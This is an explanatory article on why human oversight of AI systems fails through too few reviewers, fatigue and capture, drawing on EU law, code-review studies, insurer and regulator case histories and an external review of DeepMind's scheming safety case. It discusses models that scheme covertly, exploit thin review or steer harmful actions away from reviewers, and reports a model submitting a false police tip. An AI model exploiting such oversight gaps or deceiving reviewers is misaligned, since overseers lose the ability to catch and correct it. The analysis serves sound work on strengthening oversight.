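# How Human Oversight of AI Systems Fails: Capture, Fatigue and Too Few Reviewers

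## What does it mean for control of an AI system to depend on its overseers?

Human oversight of an AI system means having people watch what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. Laws require it, and companies that build AI cite it as a safeguard. A small example is clicking "approve" before an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, runs a command or sends an email. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so an arrangement that looks thorough on paper but lowers neither is ineffective.

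Much of this protection exists only while somebody carries out a rule, such as reviewing an output, reporting an incident or holding a release until testing is finished. This kind of control is *policy-dependent*. The *overseers* are the people who carry out the rules, whether they work for the user, the developer or the state.

Suppose a company wants to keep an agent from deleting customer records. It can tell staff to read every database command before approving it, which works when the person on duty reads the commands, understands them and is willing to refuse. Or it can give the agent read-only access to the database, which protects the records even when nobody is on duty.

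### Rules and barriers

Workplace safety guidance has long made the same distinction. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks five ways of dealing with a hazard: remove it, substitute something safer, block it with engineering controls, set administrative controls, and provide protective equipment. Engineering controls are physical, and OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), from the US workplace safety regulator, gives machine guards and interlocks as examples. Administrative controls change how people work, through procedures, training and warnings.

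NIOSH ranks the first three methods higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. NIOSH says the best engineering controls are part of the equipment's original design, need little action from the user and prevent the user from tampering with them.

Controls on AI agents can be sorted the same way. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) covers commonly proposed controls, including sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), rate limits, kill switches and mandatory human approval at certain points. A sandbox functions like a machine guard, while an approval step is an administrative control, however much software surrounds it. A kill switch falls in between, because even a perfectly reliable one does nothing until a person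 decides to use it.

A software barrier, such as a limit on an agent's permissions, does not need anyone's attention at the moment of danger. But it still depends on the people who set it and those who may later relax it, since an administrator can widen the agent's permissions in a minute. This makes the distinction between barriers and human oversight less clear in software than on a factory floor. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also lists gaps in the specification, faults in the control system and deliberate bypass as ways that barriers fail.

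Manheim and Homewood argue that a barrier, or fixed limit, is enough by itself only where designers can formalise every relevant situation in advance. Engineers do this routinely for simple devices such as fuel injector pumps, which in any case run too fast for a human to supervise. Designers are far from being able to do it for a general-purpose agent that does open-ended office work or programming. Such an agent often needs the same access to do its job that it would need to cause damage, so developers and their customers leave the remaining risk to human judgment. Many systems combine fixed limits with human supervision. For example, an aircraft's automatic flight guidance has approved limits of altitude, speed and weather, and pilots also monitor it.

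Manheim and Homewood draw a different line, between control and oversight, and readers who know their paper should keep the two apart. For them, *control* is operational: it acts before or during use and aims to prevent a failure. *Oversight* happens afterwards, or sits at the level of policy and governance, and works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm therefore needs some form of control to act through. In their scheme a person who approves each action is exercising control, just as a sandbox is. Dependence on overseers cuts across that division:

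| Arrangement | Class in Manheim and Homewood | Does it need people to carry out a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, or no access rights | Control (technical) | Only when someone sets or changes it |
| A person approves each action | Control (human) | Yes, every time |
| Staff attack a model before release to find its faults | Oversight (preventive) | Yes |
| Managers review incidents afterwards | Oversight (after the fact) | Yes |

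The word "oversight" has its everyday, wider meaning in what follows, and takes in the last three rows.

### Who the overseers are

Overseers sit at several levels, and the same weakness can look quite different from one level to the next.

- **The user.** A programmer reads the command that a coding agent proposes to run, and approves or refuses it.
- **The professional reviewer.** A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a patient's scan, an example that Gaube and colleagues use.
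- **The company's safety staff.** A developer's own team attacks a new model before release and advises on whether the release should go ahead.
- **The outside evaluator.** Six specialists examined Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.
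- **The regulator.** The European Commission's text of Article 26 of the EU's AI Act provides an example. A business that has reason to think a high-risk AI system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the national market surveillance authority.

One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool is also its first overseer.

Higher levels of oversight depend on lower ones for information. A user sees an action before it happens, but a regulator usually learns of it later, from a report that somebody lower down chose to write. If the radiologist misses the error, the hospital has nothing to report and the authority has nothing to investigate. Adding a level at the top therefore does little to address failures that nobody at the bottom has noticed.

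### A simple chain

For an overseer to stop a harmful action, three things have to happen. Somebody must look at the action, notice that it is harmful, and then do something about it in time. Written as a formula:

**share of harm stopped = coverage × detection rate × chance that the overseer acts on what was found**

*Coverage* is the share of decisions that a human examines at all. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful items that reviewers notice among those they review. The formula is this reference's own simplification of "Coverage × Detection × Remediation", a metric that Manheim and Homewood suggest for cases where no other quantitative measure exists. It replaces remediation, or repair after the event, with a narrower term: whether the overseer acts.

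In a hypothetical example, an AI system attempts 100 harmful actions. Reviewers examine 40 of them, recognise half of those as harmful, and act on 80% of the 20 they recognise, so they stop 16. Of the 84 that go ahead, reviewers never examined 60, passed 20 as harmless, and let 4 through despite recognising them as harmful.

Because the three factors multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them, even though none sounds disastrous alone. If the other two factors stayed the same, perfect detection would raise the total from 16 to 32, reviewers who always acted would raise it only to 20, and examining every action would raise it to 40.

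Each weakness covered in later sections mainly affects one factor. Having too few reviewers for the volume of decisions lowers coverage. Fatigue lowers the detection rate, since a tired reviewer still opens the file but notices less in it. Capture, in which an overseer has come to serve the interests of the party under review, lowers the chance of action because the overseer finds the problem but does not act on it.

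Gaube and colleagues draw on the psychology of monitoring to break down the last two factors in a compatible way. To detect a problem, overseers must have the relevant information, notice the signs of the problem in it, and interpret those signs correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, and an available intervention with tolerable drawbacks. Capture reduces their willingness, but reviewers may also fail to act for more mundane reasons, such as lacking permission to halt the system.

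The chain leaves a good deal out:

- It assumes that harmful actions are as likely as harmless ones to come up for review. Reviewers who pick the riskiest cases will do better than their coverage suggests, and a system that steers its worst actions away from review will make them do worse.
- It counts every harmful action equally, so a rude email weighs as much as a deleted database.
- It ignores false alarms. An overseer who refused everything would score perfectly and make the system useless.
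- It treats the three factors as separate, although in practice they affect one another.

Human involvement also fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand the situation and react, as Manheim and Homewood point out. In the chain, a correct decision that comes too late counts as no action.

### What European law asks of overseers

The most prominent legal example of policy-dependent control is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They also include AI built into products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices.

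Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
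- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Most of this concerns the detection and power-to-act parts of the chain, and much less of it concerns coverage. Measures must be "commensurate with the risks", but Article 14 sets no minimum share of outputs that a person must examine and no ratio of overseers to decisions. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or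 national law considers it disproportionate. Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the deployer, who in many cases will be the overseer's employer. The clause on automation bias requires that people stay aware of the tendency, but not that they resist it.

The Act does not rely on people alone. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Article 14 aims human oversight at the risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

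None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up the competent authorities, which oversee compliance.

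### What DeepMind's safety case assumed

Developers also rely on overseers, sometimes less visibly. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering the model's use inside the company. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

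DeepMind argued roughly that a scheming model would need two abilities to do severe harm: situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither. The level of stealth required depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company, and that a model under comparable oversight would face the same obstacle. If the oversight is weaker, a less stealthy model could do serious damage, and the test results are less reassuring.

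Barrett and colleagues, who spent about four person-months on their review and published it in April 2026, objected to this premise on five grounds.

1. The safety case does not specify the oversight. It leaves open who reviews, who can approve, how fast anyone can intervene and how a problem moves up the organisation.
2. It asserts that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm without demonstrating it. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.
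3. AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter here. They work faster and at larger scale, many copies may share the same flaw, and together they may produce more than people can realistically review.
4. Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the case assumes, because productivity pressure favours lighter checks, review capacity is unlikely to keep pace with output, and trust in the system grows.
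5. Human overseers fail in predictable ways, among them automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's own outputs.

They added that the arrangement may not stay stable. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools later used to oversee AI, the oversight is no longer independent of the systems being overseen.

The two accidents are good counterexamples to a flat claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, since both happened without anyone needing to hide anything. They are weaker evidence of how often oversight fails, because we have no count of the dangerous changes that ordinary checks caught. The reviewers argue only that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will follow. DeepMind had itself listed several of the same weaknesses. It is also unclear whether the company used the document in deciding to deploy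 the model or meant it as exploratory research. The criticism is much more serious if the document informed that decision.

Others think the comparison with employees holds up rather well. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that people already delegate work to each other with imperfect but good enough methods of supervision, and that many of these methods will carry over to AI agents, some working better than they do on humans. This is a reasonable starting point, and nothing in the DeepMind review refutes it for a single agent working at a pace its supervisor can follow. The disagreement is sharpest over volume. An employer can get by with checking a fraction of an employee's work partly because one person produces only so much in a day. If a company runs hundreds of agents with the same few reviewers, they check a smaller share of the work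 even though each reviewer is as careful as before.

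## How many decisions can human reviewers check?

The share of an AI system's work that people can check depends on how many reviewers there are, how long they work and how long each case takes. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of decisions the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time:

**capacity = reviewers × hours worked ÷ time per case**

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on reviews, at five minutes a case, can check 72 cases, so a team of ten can check 720. If 5,000 cases arrive each day, the team can spend five minutes each on 720 of them (14%) or 43 seconds each on all 5,000. Giving every case five minutes would take 70 reviewers.

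The time each review takes depends partly on the person who submits the work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about changes written by AI. Respondents did not reject these changes out of hand, but they wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or refuse it. Even a correct change can be slow to review if nobody explains what it is for, so AI tools can reduce the effort of producing changes without necessarily reducing the effort of checking them.

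### Checking a few cases well or all of them quickly

Whether it is better to review a sample carefully or skim everything depends on how much more reviewers notice when they spend longer on each item. Suppose a reviewer who spends five minutes on each item notices 60% of the harmful ones. By reviewing 14.4% of the items, they find about 9% of all the harmful ones (0.144 × 0.6). Skimming every item for 43 seconds is better if the reviewer notices more than 9% of the harmful ones at that speed.

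Forty-three seconds is plenty of time to review a command that deletes a whole database, but it is too short even to read a 500-line change to a payment system, where the detection rate may be close to zero. A team that samples has a record that 86% of the cases went unexamined, whereas a team that skims has an approval on file for every case.

### Why delay grows before capacity runs out

Daily totals hide a further problem, because cases do not arrive evenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model of this. One reviewer takes cases in order, the cases arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies at random around an average. In the long run:

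**mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)**

A case's time in the system is the wait plus the review. The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer could finish in an hour if they never ran out of work. At five minutes a case, the service rate is 12 cases an hour.

| Load | Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system | In multiples of the review time |
|---|---|---|---|
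| 50% | 6 | 10 minutes | 2 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 50 minutes | 10 |
| 99% | 11.88 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 100 |

Raising a reviewer's load from 90% to 99% adds about one case an hour but makes the mean time ten times as long. This happens because a reviewer can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. When several cases arrive together, the reviewer can clear the backlog only in spare time, which is 10% of the day at 90% load and 1% at 99%.

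Real teams have shorter waits than this model predicts. Ten reviewers who share one queue keep waits much shorter at the same load, because a case waits only when all ten are busy. More uniform review times also shorten waits. But waits still rise sharply near full load. If every reviewer is busy all day, reviews will be slow, so a team that must respond quickly needs some idle time.

Above 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. In the example with 5,000 arrivals a day and a capacity of 720, the backlog grows each day by 4,280 cases, which would take the reviewers nearly six days to check.

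### The ways out

Apart from hiring, an overloaded team can respond in five ways, and most teams mix them.

- **Delay.** Cases wait their turn. If the AI system must wait for approval, its work stops. If it carries on in the meantime, the review may come after the harm.
- **Haste.** Reviewers spend less time on each case, and the detection rate falls.
- **Sampling.** The team checks a chosen share. Coverage falls by a known amount, and a random sample also gives an estimate of how many bad cases are among the rest.
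- **Skipping.** Cases go through unreviewed because nobody got to them, without anyone having decided which ones could safely do so.
- **Automation.** Software does the checking. Human coverage falls, and the protection is then only as good as the software.

Of the five, only delay leaves coverage and the detection rate unchanged. It is also the most visible, because people waiting for an approval complain at once, while a lower detection rate may go unnoticed for months.

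### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The firm measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed change to software, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The paper uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

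The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times that of early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to check. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so the number of pull requests understates the extra reading.

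| Share of pull requests with... | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, since they reviewed 68% of 3.1 times the volume. But the typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found no problems. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if each person had a fixed amount of close attention and approved the remaining pull requests without reading them closely.

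The company's delays followed the queueing curve for a while. The time within which nine in ten pull requests were finished rose through 2025 to about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because a smaller share of pull requests went through human review with comments, not because reviewers became faster. For pull requests that did receive such a review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, still above the 63 hours before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

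The loss of human review was not specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision.

### Did quality suffer?

Developers did not have to undo more changes after merging them, which suggests that lighter review did not let many more faults through. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one, fell slightly across the company and did not rise when individual developers started using AI. Developers were also not unusually likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the software within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change.

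This is evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which challenges the view that less human review must quickly produce worse software. Automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch, or many of the earlier human reviews may have caught little.

He and colleagues limit the inference in several ways:

- Developers may have used AI for safer changes, since nobody assigned the work at random.
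- A growing number of pull requests dilutes the share that are reversals.
- Reversals and quick fixes are short-term signs that miss many defects, service failures and the slow build-up of code that is hard to maintain.
- The link between a change and a later fix is coarse, because the data do not show which files each one touched.
- The study covers one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so conditions were unusually favourable.

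The study found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out some harm to it. The result is also hard to apply to safety. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it, and a company where fewer people read the code may notice fewer faults. The revert rate also mostly reflects ordinary bugs, so it is weak evidence of how well the remaining review would catch a rare change that does serious damage, or one that an AI system had disguised.

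### Does automated review relieve the reviewers?

A much larger survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It covered 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Some 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often.

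At this company, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing. Of those users, 78% reported better reviews and 68% reported faster ones. Yet they also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than respondents who had not used AI for reviewing, probably because people with heavy loads are more likely to turn to the tools. The survey cannot show what would have happened without the tools, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. It does suggest that the time saved per review has not offset the growth in volume.

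### Review in open-source AI projects

One company's records may not be typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured review in 2,135 public software projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents appeared in the data, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

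Here the share of changes that people reviewed mostly held steady. Among changes with no detected AI use, people reviewed roughly 80% in both periods. The figure for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes. The gap seems to come from a few very busy projects.

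The exception is a group of 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the decline was milder, to around 40%. Meanwhile, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

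Reviews became less deep for changes both with and without detected AI use. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures imply that people wrote about 50% more comments on changes without detected AI use in June 2026 than in March 2024, but they reviewed three times as many lines, across a larger set of projects.

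The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally comment on, so an increase in such files would lower the comment rate even if reviewers were as careful as ever. The detection methods find only AI use that leaves a trace, about 17% of pull requests by the end, so the "non-AI" group certainly contains some AI-written code. Subject to these limitations, comments per line of code fell both in the open-source projects and at the company in He and colleagues' study. Coverage fell sharply at the company and among the highest-volume open-source accounts, but not in the rest of the open-source sample.

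### What AI developers say about their own reviews

The companies that build the most capable models are probably further along than either group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who also quote the companies and their staff. Anthropic has predicted that if its people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude generates it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive, and added: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

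Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

Remarks by individual employees do not show how common the habit is. No leading developer has published figures on how well its staff understand what their agents produce, so outsiders cannot tell whether Selsam is typical. Anthropic's choice of the word "bottleneck" is also revealing, because a company in a race has an obvious reason to remove one. The firm that He and colleagues studied removed its own by letting work bypass the reviewers.

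Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to judge, a problem researchers have long expected. They propose comprehension audits, discussed later, which test whether staff understand the work they are responsible for.

### A journal with more papers than reviewers

In academic publishing, as in software, AI has raised the number of cases faster than the number of people who can judge them. Journals depend on volunteers to review papers. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at Organization Science, a management journal its authors help to edit. Submissions were 42% higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The comparison may understate the rise because the earlier period includes the first year of ChatGPT,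 which OpenAI released in November 2022. Papers with AI-written text account for nearly all of the growth.

The editors cope mainly by rejecting papers before review. Since the release of ChatGPT, they have rejected 44% of papers at this stage when the abstract showed little or no AI writing, and 70% when a detection program scored the abstract as mostly AI-written. They invited authors to revise and resubmit only 3% of the mostly AI-written papers, compared with 12% of the papers with little or no AI writing. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decision. The gap may therefore exist more because people who submit weak papers use AI heavily than because heavy AI use makes papers weak.

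This filter protects reviewers by moving the work to editors, who still have to read each paper closely enough to reject it. Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired". Reviewers have also begun to automate their work, and Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30% of reviews involve some AI. The editors find these reviews narrower and rely instead on human-written reviews and their own judgment.

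### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. According to internal documents and former employees, the software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for each test or treatment. If it was not, the claim went to a doctor, who signed off on refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

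Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

Cost explains why Cigna didn't hire the extra doctors. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such claims without reviewing them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would be inefficient and would require many more medical directors. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

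Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether a patient receives care. The company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court papers quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

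Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge found none of the six plaintiffs had adequately stated a claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to amend it. According to Courthouse News, three plaintiffs dropped out because Cigna said PxDx had never handled their claims. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, not whether they are true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

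The 1.2-second figure therefore comes from leaked documents and former employees, and no court has tested it. If it is roughly right, Cigna had full coverage on paper because a doctor signed every refusal, but its detection rate was near zero because doctors who never open a patient's file cannot notice that the software is wrong about that patient.

### A false tip to the police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. It took two months to detect and report what the model had done, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

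It is unclear from the delay alone whether Anthropic had too few people to read its records or had not assigned anyone to read these ones. Either way, a person asked to approve the message before it was sent could have refused it in a moment, while a reviewer two months later could only tell the police.

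## What happens when public agencies get more cases than they can handle?

Patent offices, drug regulators and immigration tribunals were short of reviewers long before there was any AI output to review. They record who decided each case, how long the decision took and, sometimes, how it turned out. Researchers have used those records to study whether decisions get worse when reviewers have less time for each case, a question that could not be settled with the software company's data.

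### Patent examiners with half the time

A US patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to judge whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so the examiner has to grant the patent unless they can give a reason for refusing it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search, the letters to the applicant and often an interview with the applicant's lawyer.

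Each time a Patent Office examiner moves up a pay grade, the Office cuts the hours it allows per application by roughly 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at GS-7, a junior grade, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners. Their data cover about 1.16 million applications and 9,000 examiners, with decisions up to July 2012.

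Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion and were 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than they had been at GS-7. The difference was 10.3 points when the analysis separated promotion from years of experience. The overall grant rate was 68%.

The extra patents also looked weaker. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents, which takes longer than finding one that already describes it. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of their rejections based on obviousness fell by five percentage points, from an average of about 45%. The European and Japanese patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among US patents whose owners also applied to both offices, those granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to win approval from both than those granted at GS-7.

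However, senior examiners can also sign off on decisions without a supervisor, so they might grant more because nobody checks their work rather than because they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Grant rates then drifted back down the longer an examiner stayed at one grade, which fits people learning to work within a new time limit better than it fits people slacking off. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax their checks as examiners rise.

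Another doubt concerns Frakes and Wasserman's assumption that applications are generally assigned at random within a technology group. Righi and Simcoe (2019), in *Patent examiner specialization*, found that examiners specialise and that the more specialised ones grant fewer patents. If promotion also changed the mix of applications an examiner received, that change would account for part of the effect. Frakes and Wasserman checked two traits that examiners cannot influence, the applicant's size and earlier filings abroad, and found that neither changed much with promotion. The finding probably holds despite both doubts, though the exact size of the effect is less certain.

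The patent figures also bear on the earlier choice between checking a few cases well and checking all of them quickly. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the grant rate would fall from 68% to about 54%, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. If the 46% refused under those conditions are exactly the applications that deserve refusal, examiners with GS-14 hours, about half as many, would refuse only 27% of applications, or 59% of the bad ones. But they could examine twice as many applications in the same total time. Examining half the applications thoroughly and granting the rest unread would stop only 50% of the bad ones, so examining all of them quickly would do slightly better. This result applies to a cut from 45 hours to 23, and it would be reckless to assume that it also applies to a cut from hours to minutes.

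### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale, has worked to deadlines since 1992. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the agency has to review nine in ten applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for the others. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

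In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline.

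Carpenter admitted mistakes in the data, corrected them and stood by the conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports the new figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). If five of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%, so a few disputed dates could account for most of the difference.

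Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the subject with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first looked at the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate among priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

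They then examined the safety of 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.27 times the odds of getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

This version also drew a rebuttal, *Time Enough for Safety*, in which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the data and wrote that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables, meaning other factors that could explain both the timing and the safety problems. For example, a drug with worrying trial results might both take longer to review, and so reach the deadline, and prove more dangerous. After cleaning the data and including plausible confounders, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

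There is good evidence that deadlines affect when the FDA decides, and Throckmorton's own remark supports it. Whether the hurried decisions are worse is still in dispute. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides some independent evidence that they are. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even without explicit quotas. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in these surges had more reported harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. Difficult cases taking longer is less likely to explain this result, because a drug's dangers have no obvious connection with December, but regulators may still choose which files to finish before a holiday.

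Carpenter and colleagues suspect that if haste lowers quality, it does so late in the review. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines leave less time for the final deliberations, when the agency decides on a drug's label and how to communicate its risks.

### A tribunal that shortened its decisions

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders. According to the Department of Justice (1999), new appeals nearly doubled from 14,233 in the 1994 fiscal year to 28,146 in 1998. Panels of three members had normally decided appeals, but in 1999 the department let a single member affirm a judge's decision without writing an opinion if the result was correct and any errors were harmless. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) reports that independent auditors called this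 change an "unqualified success".

In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft went much further. The Department of Justice (2002) said it aimed to make decisions by a single member the "dominant method" for most cases. The final rule, the Department of Justice's *Board of Immigration Appeals* (2002), was meant to reduce delays, keep up with new cases and cut the backlog. Ashcroft's response to the shortage of reviewer time also included cutting the Board from 23 members to 11.

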